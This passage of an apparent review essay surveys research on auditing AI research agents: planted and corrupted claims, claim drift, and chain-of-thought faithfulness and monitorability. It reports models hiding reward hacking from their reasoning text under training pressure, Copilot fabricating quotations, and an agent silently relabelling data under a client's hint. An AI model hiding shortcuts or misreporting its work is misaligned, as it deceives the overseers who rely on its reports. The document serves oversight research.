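Leakage showed the largest gain, presumably because an auditor can see in the code whether the training data include the test set. The false alarms would be a serious problem in practice. If one paper in ten had a fault, an auditor with these overall rates would flag about 35 of every 100 papers, and only 8 of those would be faulty.

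Several features of the design favoured the auditor with records. It was told which fault to look for and had a list of rules for recognising it. Leakage and flattering measures were rare or absent in the real projects, so Luo and colleagues inserted them by hand. For leakage, they changed the code and then altered the logs to match, which guaranteed that the logs contained evidence of the fault. If they did not change the papers too, nobody could have found the leak from the paper alone. They published results only for logs and code together, so the benefit of the logs alone is unknown.

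The published prompt for detecting selection by test score ends by asking whether the paper involves data leakage. If the auditor received the prompt in that form, the wrong question may have lowered its score.

Two larger studies from 2026 did not use planted faults. In *FARS* (2026), human reviewers compared AI-written papers with their code, logs and raw outputs. Of 282 reviews, 44.0 per cent described at least one integrity failure, such as a number that the reviewer could not trace, though only 16.7 per cent recorded a formal violation. *FARS* describes the most serious failures as "reliably caught", but nobody knows how many the reviewers missed.

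In *RECLAIM* (2026), a model audited agents' attempts to reproduce machine-learning papers. It traced each number in an agent's report to the run that had produced it. Its verdicts on whether an attempt had succeeded agreed with human graders' at an F1 of 0.82 across 396 runs. These figures all come from auditors who had the records, so neither study measures how much the records helped.

### Corrupted claims

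In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) report a newer comparison with and without records. DiscoveryAgent, their own research system, works in rounds, each of which tests one hypothesis through a series of queries to specialised agents. After each query, the software saves its entire state with a readable summary of the query and its result. It also keeps every version of the code, and after each round it updates a plain-language account of the findings so far.

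Queen and colleagues had three systems build a program to classify variable stars, which change in brightness. Two were automated researchers, one of them Kosmos, and the third was a general coding agent that they repeatedly prompted to continue. They took 50 claims from each system's final report and corrupted 25 of them, repeating this five times with a different selection each time. The corruptions included changing a number, inflating an effect, removing a caveat and describing a validation procedure that had never taken place.

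The auditor was a model from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, which labelled each claim "supported", "misrepresented" or "uncertain". With DiscoveryAgent's records, the strongest version, GPT-5.6 Sol, reached an F1 of 0.965. An auditor that found 24 of the 25 corrupted claims and raised one false alarm would score about the same. GPT-5.6 Sol scored lower with the other systems' records, and weaker versions of the model lost more accuracy on those records than on DiscoveryAgent's.

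When GPT-5.6 Sol had only the reports, its F1 fell to 0.268 for DiscoveryAgent, 0.135 for Kosmos and 0.315 for the coding agent. Flagging every claim would score 0.67, but a lower score can reflect caution. Only "misrepresented" counted as a detection, and a sensible auditor with no records should often answer "uncertain". An auditor that flagged four corrupted claims and no sound ones would score only 0.28. Part of the gap between 0.268 and 0.965 therefore reflects how Queen and colleagues scored uncertainty. The rest is still large, because few readers could tell from a report alone that someone had changed one of its numbers.

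### Evidence that was present but scattered

All the auditors with records had far more material than the report, but its organisation depended on the system. Kosmos supplied 50 separate bundles of notebooks, transcripts and files. The coding agent left one working folder of logs, code, data and figures that had grown throughout the run. Queen and colleagues describe four corruptions that some or all auditors missed.

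| Corruption | Where the evidence was | Audits that caught it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of stars with data in one colour band raised from 44.3% to 58.7% | Kosmos: in a separate output that the relevant summary only pointed to | 3 of 6 |
| Confusion between two rare types of star lowered from 43% to 34% | Kosmos: inside a notebook's output, not in the main results table | 5 of 9 |
| Warning removed about using the same data to choose and evaluate a model | Coding agent: spread across separate experiments | 0 of 3 |
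| Scores for rare types inflated | Coding agent: in several summaries that mixed figures from different versions of the model | 7 of 9 |

In each of these cases, the evidence was available, but the auditors did not find it or did not connect it to the claim. Better protection against tampering would not have helped. Lincoln and Guba anticipated this problem when they asked for both the data and links between the data and the findings.

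The comparison does not isolate the effect of organisation, however, because each system did its own research and made its own claims, some of which may have been easier to check. Queen and colleagues had other models rate the difficulty of the corruptions without knowing which system each came from, and DiscoveryAgent kept its advantage among corruptions of similar difficulty. Its running account of the findings could also have helped if it contained claims in nearly the same words as the final report. The auditor could then spot a changed number by comparing two texts the system had written, without testing whether the original number was right.

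A more informative experiment would organise the records of a single run in two ways and give each version to different auditors. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) comes somewhat closer to this. It proposes a research package with linked layers, which software can compile from an existing paper and its code. Agents given the package understood, reproduced and extended the research better than agents given the paper and code repository. But those tasks differ from finding errors, and a package that also preserves failed attempts may contain more information as well as being better organised.

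Yin, Du and colleagues (2026) argue in *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* that each claim should have its own record. Suppose a draft gives an accuracy of 87.4 per cent but the experiment's results table gives 84.7. The claim's record would identify the table, the value taken from it and the result of the check, so a reviewer could list every mismatched number without reading thousands of log entries. *From Prose to Properties* (2026) builds on a related format in which each record also states the claim's scope and what would disprove it. That would help an auditor look for contrary evidence, although someone would still have to decide whether the evidence is sufficient.

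Yin and colleagues have not yet tested whether their records help reviewers. They propose comparing their records with the best existing ones rather than with a deliberately weak alternative. They would measure how long reviewers take to find unsupported claims and how well reviewers agree about causes.

### Eight reviewers and thirty-six errors

Queen and colleagues also tested human reviewers. They generated a paper from a DiscoveryAgent run on predicting the effects of mutations in proteins, then used language models to suggest errors to plant. After they removed duplicates, obvious errors and errors that nobody could reasonably find in an hour, 36 remained.

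Eight machine-learning researchers each had an hour to review the paper. Four received the paper and the code. The other four also received DiscoveryAgent's saved records and an AI assistant that could search them.

| | Paper and code | Paper, code, records and assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 4 | 4 |
| Findings reported | 21 | 33 |
| Findings that matched a planted error | 1 | 14 |
| Different planted errors found per reviewer | 0.25 | 3.50 |

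The records may not be the main reason for this large difference. Queen and colleagues told the group without records not to use AI tools. An assistant that could search only the paper and code might have found many of the same errors, since some of the errors misrepresented the code. To separate the effect of the records from that of the assistant, the experiment would have needed a group with the assistant but no records and another with the records but no assistant.

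The groups were also very small. Queen and colleagues report a fourteenfold advantage in their abstract, but it would have been sevenfold if the group without records had matched one more planted error. They were also testing their own system, so having an outside group repeat the experiment would be more useful than adding a few reviewers.

Even the better-equipped reviewers, who had an hour and a capable assistant, each found only about a tenth of the planted errors. Nineteen of their 33 findings matched no planted error. These may have been false alarms or real faults in the paper, which an AI system had written.

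### Drift from evidence to claim

A report can also become wrong gradually, as an agent changes its design without updating its description of what it did. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*, call this claim drift, which they define as an unresolved mismatch between a claim a system presents as supported and the sources, code or experiments behind it. Their research system, XCIENTIST, keeps these records connected as a project changes.

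Auditors check whether each cited source supports the idea attributed to it, whether the code implements the method described, and whether the experiments support the conclusion. In a traffic-forecasting project, for example, XCIENTIST was supposed to add corrections to an existing model's predictions, but its first program replaced the model altogether. It would have been drift to report that program's score as the effect of the corrections, but not to change the description to match the program.

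For each link, their measure is

CDR = (*D* + *U*)/*N*

where *N* is the number of claims that need the link, *D* is the number with a confirmed mismatch and *U* is the number that the auditor could not verify. On one task, XCIENTIST made 69 claims about its experimental results. None had a confirmed mismatch and four were unverifiable, so the rate was 4/69, or 5.8 per cent.

XCIENTIST's rates ranged from 3.6 to 16.7 per cent and were lower than those of three other systems for every link on all three tasks.

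| System | Links checked | Confirmed mismatches | Unverifiable at first | Mismatches among these after a wider search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCIENTIST | 362 | 3 | 26 | 1 |
| EvoScientist | 111 | 1 | 56 | 8 |
| InternAgent-1.5 | 111 | 6 | 65 | 10 |
| AI Scientist v2 | 122 | 7 | 51 | 16 |

In the first audit, fewer than 1 per cent of links had confirmed mismatches for both XCIENTIST and EvoScientist. The combined rate of mismatched and unverifiable links was 8 per cent for XCIENTIST but 51 per cent for EvoScientist, because half of EvoScientist's links were unverifiable. The combined rate therefore mostly reflects whether an auditor could find the evidence within a fixed budget.

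Wang, Li and colleagues then had GPT-6 Astra search more widely for the missing evidence. Of the 172 unverifiable links from the three comparison systems, it found support for 113 and mismatches in 34. Counting unverifiable claims as errors would therefore have been wrong in most cases. With the new mismatches included, the mismatch rate is 1 per cent for XCIENTIST and between 8 and 19 per cent for the others, which suggests that XCIENTIST's claims were more accurate as well as easier to check.

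That conclusion is tentative because the systems made different claims. XCIENTIST's claims contributed about three times as many links as those of any other system, and narrow claims are easier to support. Human reviewers changed 6 of the 20 labels they examined, usually after finding records that the automated audit had lacked. Since nobody planted any errors, the study can't show how many mismatches the audits missed.

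The link from experiments to conclusions covers some of what Lincoln and Guba's auditor looks for in step 7. A claim fails if, for example, it attributes an improvement to one component when the experiments tested only the whole system. XCIENTIST's design for an AI memory system answered questions better than an earlier design and used 64 per cent fewer tokens. But some tests of individual components were missing, so the records could not show which changes had produced the gain.

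### Agreement with the record and correctness

Every corrupted claim in Queen and colleagues' test contradicts something in the records, so an auditor can find it by comparing the two, without asking whether the records describe good research. Suppose someone changes "22 customers left over price" to "28" in the customer analysis. An auditor with the log would see that the agent's file lists 22 and flag the claim. If someone then restored the original number, the claim would match the file and count as sound in a test of this kind, even though the agent had included nine customers whose complaint was poor value.

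Luo and colleagues studied a different kind of fault, in which a paper can report a test score accurately even though the system chose that experiment because of the score. The auditor needs the log to learn how the system made its choice, and a standard of good practice to identify that choice as a fault. This is closer to judging whether a conclusion is justified, but it is easier than the judgment in step 7 because the auditor's instructions included the standard.

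Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, directly measured the difference between records that agree and records that are correct. Dong made faulty versions of 74 small scientific calculations, each with a program, a log, a results file and a report. In 49 of the faulty versions, the report, results and log disagreed. In the other 25, Dong wrote the same wrong number into all three, either a thousand times too large or off by 5 per cent.

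A program that traced each reported number to its source flagged all 49 inconsistent versions and none of the 25 consistent ones. A language model that read the same files flagged 23 of the 25, usually by calculating the result from the code. In one case it calculated 1 where the report gave 1,000. Two of the 23 flags were based on wrong calculations. The model could do this because the calculations were small, and Dong warns against assuming that the approach would work on large ones.

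An auditor can sometimes detect an error repeated throughout the record, but only by redoing some of the work. Redoing a calculation can settle whether a number is right, but it is harder to determine whether a conclusion has ignored a plausible alternative.

In Queen and colleagues' genetics project, DiscoveryAgent reported that "relay genes", which respond to and influence many other genes, were unusually likely to be good drug targets. The researchers then used audit agents to reproduce the analysis and controlled for how thoroughly scientists had already annotated each gene. This weakened the pattern, and only the association with small-molecule drugs remained. The original log could still have been complete and the report faithful to it, because DiscoveryAgent had never controlled for annotation.

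In the same project, DiscoveryAgent grouped genes into families by the first letters of their names, so it treated all genes beginning with "CD" as related. The records showed this rule, but an auditor needed to know genetics to recognise that it made no biological sense. These cases show that auditors with good records can find such faults, but not how often they do.

### Testing full confirmability

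A test of full confirmability would need planted faults that take different kinds of work to find. Experimenters could use the following versions of the customer analysis.

| Version of the report | What the auditor would have to do |
|---|---|
| Gives 28 customers where the agent's file lists 22 | Compare the report with the log |
| Claims that the agent read all 40 transcripts when it opened 34 | Check which files the agent opened |
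| Counts a customer under "price" who wanted a working export function | Read the transcript |
| Counts every customer correctly, then concludes that a discount would have kept them | Consider other explanations and look for evidence about them |
| Uses an unusual but defensible definition of "price" and states it openly | Pass the report |

Auditors should not know which version they have. The last version tests whether they apply Lincoln and Guba's standard of reasonableness, so an auditor who rejects it should lose marks. The researchers would also have to check that their sound versions are sound. Dong's model auditor flagged 12 of the 74 supposedly clean calculations, and 8 of those flags identified real mistakes that Dong had made when constructing the calculations.

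An answer key for unwarranted conclusions is much harder to write than one for altered numbers. In statistical work, researchers can know the true explanation by generating data from a process they control, as Luo and colleagues did with their hidden rules. Interview data have no such known explanation, so a panel could judge each conclusion before any auditor sees it. Cases on which the panel splits should count as open, not as errors. *Tampered ML* (2026) offers an easier starting point by pairing an original experiment proposal with an altered version and a description of the flaw. It tests whether a model can judge the consequences of a changed method, but a proposal has no execution log to audit.

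The auditors should include people who know the field. Researchers would need at least four groups to vary the log and the AI assistant separately. With 30 people in each of four groups and an hour per review, the reviewing would take 120 hours, which is reasonable for a question that affects how much people can rely on agents' research.

A further comparison could test whether recording what the inquirer expected helps auditors find errors. DiscoveryAgent saves each hypothesis before testing it, much as the school researcher wrote down a prediction in September. Queen and colleagues did not test whether auditors find fewer errors without those hypotheses.

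## Whether a model's written reasoning can replace a reflexive journal

A reflexive journal helps an auditor find places where a researcher's expectations, rather than the evidence, shaped the findings. The auditor of the forty-customer analysis has no such journal. The company mentioned in its request that it suspected its prices were too high, and the agent later moved nine customers from "poor value" to "price". The auditor needs to know whether the remark caused the edit.

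The answer might be in the reasoning text. Suppose the agent had written, just before the edit, "These customers felt the product cost more than it was worth, so they belong under price." Few field researchers record a dated reason for a single label. But the sentence can replace a journal entry only if an auditor can learn from it what influenced the agent. Researchers study two relevant properties. *Faithfulness* is the degree to which stated reasons match what produced the behaviour, and *monitorability* is whether a reader can detect a given behaviour from the text.

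### Planted hints and edited reasoning

Experimenters usually test faithfulness by planting an influence on the model's answer. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a note that a professor favours answer C. If the model switches from A to C, the hint probably changed its answer. If the reasoning text gives other reasons for C and doesn't mention the hint, the experimenters count it as unfaithful.

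Turpin and colleagues ran tests of this kind in 2023 and found that biased prompts could change a model's answers without the model acknowledging it, as Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) recount in *Learning to Be Monitored*. In the same year, Lanham and colleagues edited the reasoning text itself by cutting it short, inserting mistakes, paraphrasing it or replacing it with filler, then checked whether the final answer changed. If the answer stays the same after a mistake is inserted, it probably did not depend on that part of the reasoning. The two tests can disagree, because a model's answer might depend on every line of its written reasoning and also on something the reasoning never mentions, such as the professor.

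In 2025, Chen and colleagues applied the hint test to newer models that write long reasoning texts. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hints 39 per cent of the time. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, objects to treating such a figure as a fixed property of a model, because somebody has to decide what counts as an acknowledgement. Young compared three ways of deciding: a search for set phrases, the same search combined with a language model, and a separate model acting as judge.

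Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, also found that hints a model never mentioned could still change its answer through the reasoning text. In the customer analysis, for example, the company's remark might lead the agent to write out every passage about cost and then base its conclusion on them. The text would give a fair account of what the agent relied on, which is a good defence of it as an explanation, but the auditor would still not know why the agent had picked those passages.

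Hint tests work only when someone has planted a hint. For ordinary texts, researchers have proposed automatic metrics of faithfulness, and in 2026 several groups checked whether these work. Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva (2026), in *Faithfulness Metrics Don't Measure Faithfulness*, designed tasks in which a model's output reveals which intermediate steps it must have computed. This let them label 3,066 texts from ten models as faithful or unfaithful. Most of the metrics did little better than guessing, and they did worse on longer texts, which is a problem for anyone auditing long agent logs.

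The best metric scored 0.70 on whole texts, meaning that it would rank a faithful text above an unfaithful one 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. For individual steps, the best score was 0.59. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes a metric that measures how much a model's answers shift when researchers remove the reasoning text. It did worse than guessing, because it clearly distinguished two models but put them in the wrong order.

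Faithfulness metrics seem to fail in the cases where an auditor most needs them. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) compared several metrics and a language model judge with human annotations, and found that 69 per cent of the unfaithful texts accompanied wrong answers.

| Score (0.5 is chance) | Texts with correct answers | Texts with wrong answers |
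|---|---|---|
| Automatic metrics | 0.63–0.67 | Not detectably above chance |
| Language model as judge | 0.83 | 0.68 |

A wrong answer predicted unfaithfulness about as well as the best metric did. An auditor can't use this predictor, because the audit is meant to find out whether the answer is wrong. The annotators could not see inside the models, so their labels may partly reflect how plausible each text looked. Gur-Arieh and colleagues make this criticism of earlier benchmarks in general.

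### Why faithfulness and monitorability need separate evidence

An auditor may not need a faithful text, as long as the text reveals the bias. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, agree that faithfulness and monitorability differ, and use two case studies to argue that evidence for either one does not establish the other.

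In the first, an open model called DeepSeek-14B examined 200 pieces of code for security flaws. The researchers found a pattern in the model's internal activity associated with the written step of identifying a flaw. Removing this pattern changed the model's verdict on 15 of 59 tasks, while removing random patterns changed between 5 and 11 verdicts. This is modest evidence that the written step played some part in how the model reached its verdict, but the researchers do not treat it as proof that the text was faithful.

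They then gave a jury of three OpenAI models the code, the reasoning text, the verdict and the correct answer, and asked them to grade each analysis as correct, partly correct or incorrect. The jury's grades matched the human grades 42 per cent of the time. Grading every analysis "correct" would have matched them 53 per cent of the time.

In one analysis, DeepSeek-14B claimed that null characters hidden in a string would make a program reserve too little memory. The jury unanimously accepted this, but the claimed overflow cannot happen because the function that measures the string and the functions that copy it all stop at the same null character. Two human experts who graded the analyses agreed with each other moderately well (a kappa of 0.56), while the jury agreed only slightly with either of them (about 0.15). Lincoln and Guba wanted a competent auditor for the same reason, since a reader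 who does not know the subject may accept an inquirer's honest explanation of a mistake.

The jury's models are no longer the strongest available, and Li, Ma and colleagues expect newer ones such as GPT-6 to do better. A stronger jury would make the written reasoning more monitorable but would provide no evidence that it is faithful.

In the second case study, a monitor succeeded. The researchers put 398 factual questions to DeepSeek-14B and added a note to each saying that an expert endorsed a particular wrong answer. The model chose the endorsed answer 112 times, including on 48 questions it had answered correctly without the note. GPT-5.4, the monitor, then examined 22 cases and identified all 11 in which the note had changed the answer.

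The monitor did not need the reasoning text to get this score. It also had the correct answer, and in every changed case the model had given the endorsed wrong answer, so a rule that checked only the final answer would also have scored 22 out of 22.

The success also does not show that the text was faithful. In a small set of texts from DeepSeek-14B, 73 per cent mentioned the expert, but this does not show that the expert affected the answer in the way the texts described. The researchers ran seven tests to find where in the model the note had its effect, so that they could compare this with the text, but none of the tests found it. The effect may be spread through the whole model, or their methods may be too weak.

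In the customer analysis, the agent might write, "The company already suspects price, so I will count these as price." An auditor would notice the bias immediately. The sentence would be useful to the auditor even if the explanation were false and the agent would have merged the labels anyway. The agent might instead explain truthfully that it treats every complaint about value as a complaint about price. An auditor who had not read the transcripts could accept this rule without realising that one of the nine customers wanted a working export function.

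### How often a monitor catches a real influence

Measuring monitorability is also difficult because an influence can be present without having caused the result. Fu and colleagues calculated how much this affects the measurement. Their method applies to the reruns of the customer analysis, where the agent merged the labels in 45 of 50 runs that included the company's remark and in 10 of 50 that didn't. Suppose a monitor reads the reasoning text for the 45 merges and finds signs of the remark's influence in 27.

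At most about 10 of the 45 merges would have happened without the remark, so it caused at least 35. If all 27 detections were among those 35, the monitor caught 77 per cent of the merges that the remark caused. But 10 of the detections could belong to merges that would have happened anyway. In that case the monitor caught only 17 of the 35, or 49 per cent. In general, the share *r* of caused results that the monitor catches lies between two bounds:

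max(0, (*t* + *R* − 1)/*R*) ≤ *r* ≤ min(1, *t*/*R*)

Here *t* is the share of the merges that the monitor flagged (27/45), and *R* is the smallest share that the remark could have caused (35/45). Fu and colleagues show that a widely used monitorability score gives the upper bound. An auditor who wants to rely on reasoning text should also ask for the lower bound.

### Text written after the answer is settled

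An auditor reads a journal partly to find out when the researcher reached a conclusion. Guba worried about researchers who present a first impression as a discovery, and something similar may happen on a smaller scale in a model's reasoning text. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, compared when nine open models settled on an answer internally with when they wrote it down.

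After each step of the text, the researchers used the model's internal state to estimate the probability it gave to the correct answer. They counted the model as settled on the answer if that probability exceeded 0.3. They called a step aligned if the model had both settled on the answer and written it, or had done neither. For example, if the model settles at step 2 of a ten-step text but writes the answer only at step 10, steps 1 and 10 are aligned and the eight between them are not, so the alignment is 20 per cent.

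Alignment averaged 61.9 per cent over seven sets of reasoning problems. The researchers classified about 168,000 mismatches, and in 58.0 per cent of them the internal estimate barely moved while the model went on writing what looked like deliberation. When the researchers replaced the text of such steps, the accuracy of the final answers hardly changed. An agent that writes a page weighing price against poor support may therefore have chosen price before it started writing.

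However, the measure would give a low alignment score to a model that settles on an answer early and then checks it, even if every line of the check was sound. That is rather harsh, since nobody would call a proof a performance because the mathematician had guessed the result first. The estimate also tracks only the correct answer, so it cannot show when a model settled on a wrong one. Alignment varied between tasks, from 91 per cent for one model on logic problems to 4 per cent for another on a planning task, so an auditor can learn little from the average about how agents label interviews.

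### Training pressure on the reasoning text

Even if reasoning text is informative today, training can change what a model writes in it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), estimates this effect. Google analysed an existing small training run that had put direct pressure on the model's reasoning text. The company looked for reward hacking, in which a model takes a shortcut to a good grade without doing the task properly.

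During training, words associated with hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning text, so anyone who read only that text would have concluded that hacking was going away. But features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26 per cent more common, and the share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

The model therefore still mentioned almost 64 per cent of its shortcuts at the end of the run, so its written reasoning remained of some use. But the trend in admissions was misleading, because a company that counted them would have seen an improvement while the model's behaviour got worse.

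Google also looked at a comparable run in which the reasoning text was no longer visible to the training process. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which suggests that pressure on the text caused the fall in the first. The first run was small and not part of any production model, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere.

Human researchers face a similar pressure when they write a journal for an auditor. If a supervisor reads the school researcher's journal every week and objects to each hostile remark about the headteacher, the researcher may become fairer to the headteacher or may just stop writing the remarks down, and the journal will look the same either way. Lincoln and Guba's approach reduces this pressure because a recorded prejudice does not by itself count against the study.

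Carcary thought that the prospect of an audit made researchers' notes fuller, which is plausible if the auditor rewards disclosure. Fu and colleagues tried the equivalent by training models to describe how hints and other planted influences had affected them, including when they had rejected the influence. Monitorability generally improved, but on one set of logic problems the score using the upper bound rose by 12 points while the score using the lower bound fell by 6, so it is unclear whether the monitor got better at catching the influences that mattered. A model could also learn to mention possible bias routinely, much as some researchers add a paragraph on reflexivity to every article.

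### The dispute over machine reflexivity

Some qualitative researchers think these experiments are irrelevant, because a model could not be reflexive even if its reasoning text were perfectly faithful. *We reject the use of generative artificial intelligence for reflexive qualitative research* (Jowsey, Braun and colleagues, 2025), an open letter signed by 419 researchers from 32 countries, is the best-known statement of this view. Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke, who co-wrote the letter, developed reflexive thematic analysis, a method of finding patterns of meaning in interviews and other texts. The letter argues that such methods require "a subjective, positioned, and reflexive researcher".

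"Positioned" means that the researcher's place in the world, such as their profession, class or history with the people in the study, affects what they notice. In a passage that Glessmer (2026) quotes, Braun and Clarke call the researcher's subjectivity a resource and "reject the notion that coding can ever be accurate", because the meaning is not fixed in the data. For them, writing a journal is part of the analysis as well as a way to help an auditor trace bias, since the researcher reaches an interpretation partly by examining their own reactions. A model's text could not replace this, because no person would have examined their own reactions in writing it.

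This is hard to dispute as a claim about reflexive thematic analysis, since the method includes self-examination by a person. But the letter also makes a broader claim, quoted in *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?* (De Paoli, 2025), that qualitative research in general "should remain a distinctly human practice". That is much less obvious. A company that wants to know how many customers left over price can use a count that an outsider has checked, whether or not anyone reflected on their own position while making it.

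De Paoli would rather ask what a person working with a model produces, and how close it comes to a human analysis, than whether a machine can be reflexive. Part of this reply concerns an earlier experiment in which some of the letter's authors asked Microsoft's Copilot to analyse five sets of interviews. For one set, in September 2024, Copilot supplied eight quotations, seven of them fabricated and one altered. It also failed to provide the trail of decisions the researchers had requested. De Paoli objects that they gave Copilot all the interviews and every stage of the analysis in a single prompt, and barely tried to improve the result.

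The objection to the experiment is fair, and newer models would presumably do better. But a result could resemble a human analyst's and still not be supported by the data, because a human analyst might also have filed "poor value" under "price". Dividing the work into steps would give an auditor more to check, but it would not show what the model expected to find.

Other replies defend models as aids to a reflexive person. Friese, Nguyen-Trung and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Positions*, warn that outright rejection could isolate qualitative research from developments elsewhere. Ibrahim, Nelson and Voyer, in *Should Generative AI be Used in Reflexive Qualitative Research?*, argue that language models suit qualitative work because they take account of context. Greenhalgh, in *Reflexive Qualitative Research and Generative AI*, shares many of the letter's concerns but distinguishes AI-led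 analysis from human-led work. This distinction is the most useful one for an auditor because it determines whose journal to ask for.

### Keeping a person responsible for the journal

In several projects, a person keeps the journal and a model does the routine work. *Efficiency with Rigor!* (Gao, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) describes MindCoder, a tool that groups passages into codes and checks the codes against the text. The researcher then interprets the results and writes memos, and the software logs each of the researcher's steps. Twelve people tried MindCoder and a commercial alternative, and two outside experts judged MindCoder's results more trustworthy. However, the study did not plant errors to test whether that trust was deserved.

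In *On the Use of Large Language Models for Qualitative Synthesis*, Pizard, Moreira and colleagues (2025) used models in two trials to combine the findings of earlier studies. Pizard kept a personal diary of key decisions, and the team saved video recordings of its meetings and full logs of its exchanges with the models. An auditor could compare the diary with the recordings and logs, which is rarely possible with a lone field researcher's journal. In *Technological reflexivity in practice*, Wheeler (2026) extends reflexivity to the tools by comparing how ChatGPT and two older analysis programs shaped the same researcher's work.

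These arrangements depend on a person who takes part in the analysis. Nobody at the company watched the agent change the nine labels. The employee who requested the analysis could keep an honest and useful diary about suspecting the prices, but it would not mention the merge because the employee did not know about it. For a person to be responsible for that decision, the agent would have to stop and ask before changing the labels.

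### What people can report about their own reasons

Reasoning text can be unfaithful, but that alone is not a reason to reject it, since human diaries can be unfaithful too. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking passers-by to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, but nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked. This was essentially the hint test carried out on people, and they did no better than the models at reporting what had influenced them.

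In a 2005 experiment, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people which of two photographed faces they found more attractive, then secretly handed them the other photograph. Most did not notice the switch, and some explained their choice by citing features of the face they had rejected. These choices were quick and mattered little, and a researcher who has thought about a school for a year may well understand their own decisions better. Still, an auditor should not assume that a sincere journal entry gives the true cause of a decision.

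Nisbett and Wilson held that people can report what they are paying attention to or what they plan to do much better than why they did something. This suggests treating journal entries that state expectations differently from those that explain decisions. The school researcher's September prediction that teachers would sort pupils by test scores stated an expectation and required no insight into its causes. "I chose this label because the teacher sounded hostile" is a claim about a cause, and could be wrong even if the researcher believes it.

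An auditor can treat an agent's text in the same way. The auditor can take a prediction or counting rule that the agent recorded in advance at face value and compare it with what happened later, but needs other evidence, such as reruns, to check a stated cause. Agents still have no equivalent of the reactions that researchers develop over months of fieldwork, though this matters less for work on stored documents.

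An auditor can also treat a stated cause as a prediction and test it. Mayne, Kang and colleagues found that a model's explanations consistently, though imperfectly, help an observer predict how it will behave on related inputs. The agent explained that customers who feel the product cost more than it was worth belong under "price". The auditor could write a new transcript in which a customer complains that the product was not worth its cost because reports loaded slowly, and give it to the agent with and without the company's remark. If the agent files this customer under "price" only when the remark is there, its explanation left out the remark's influence.
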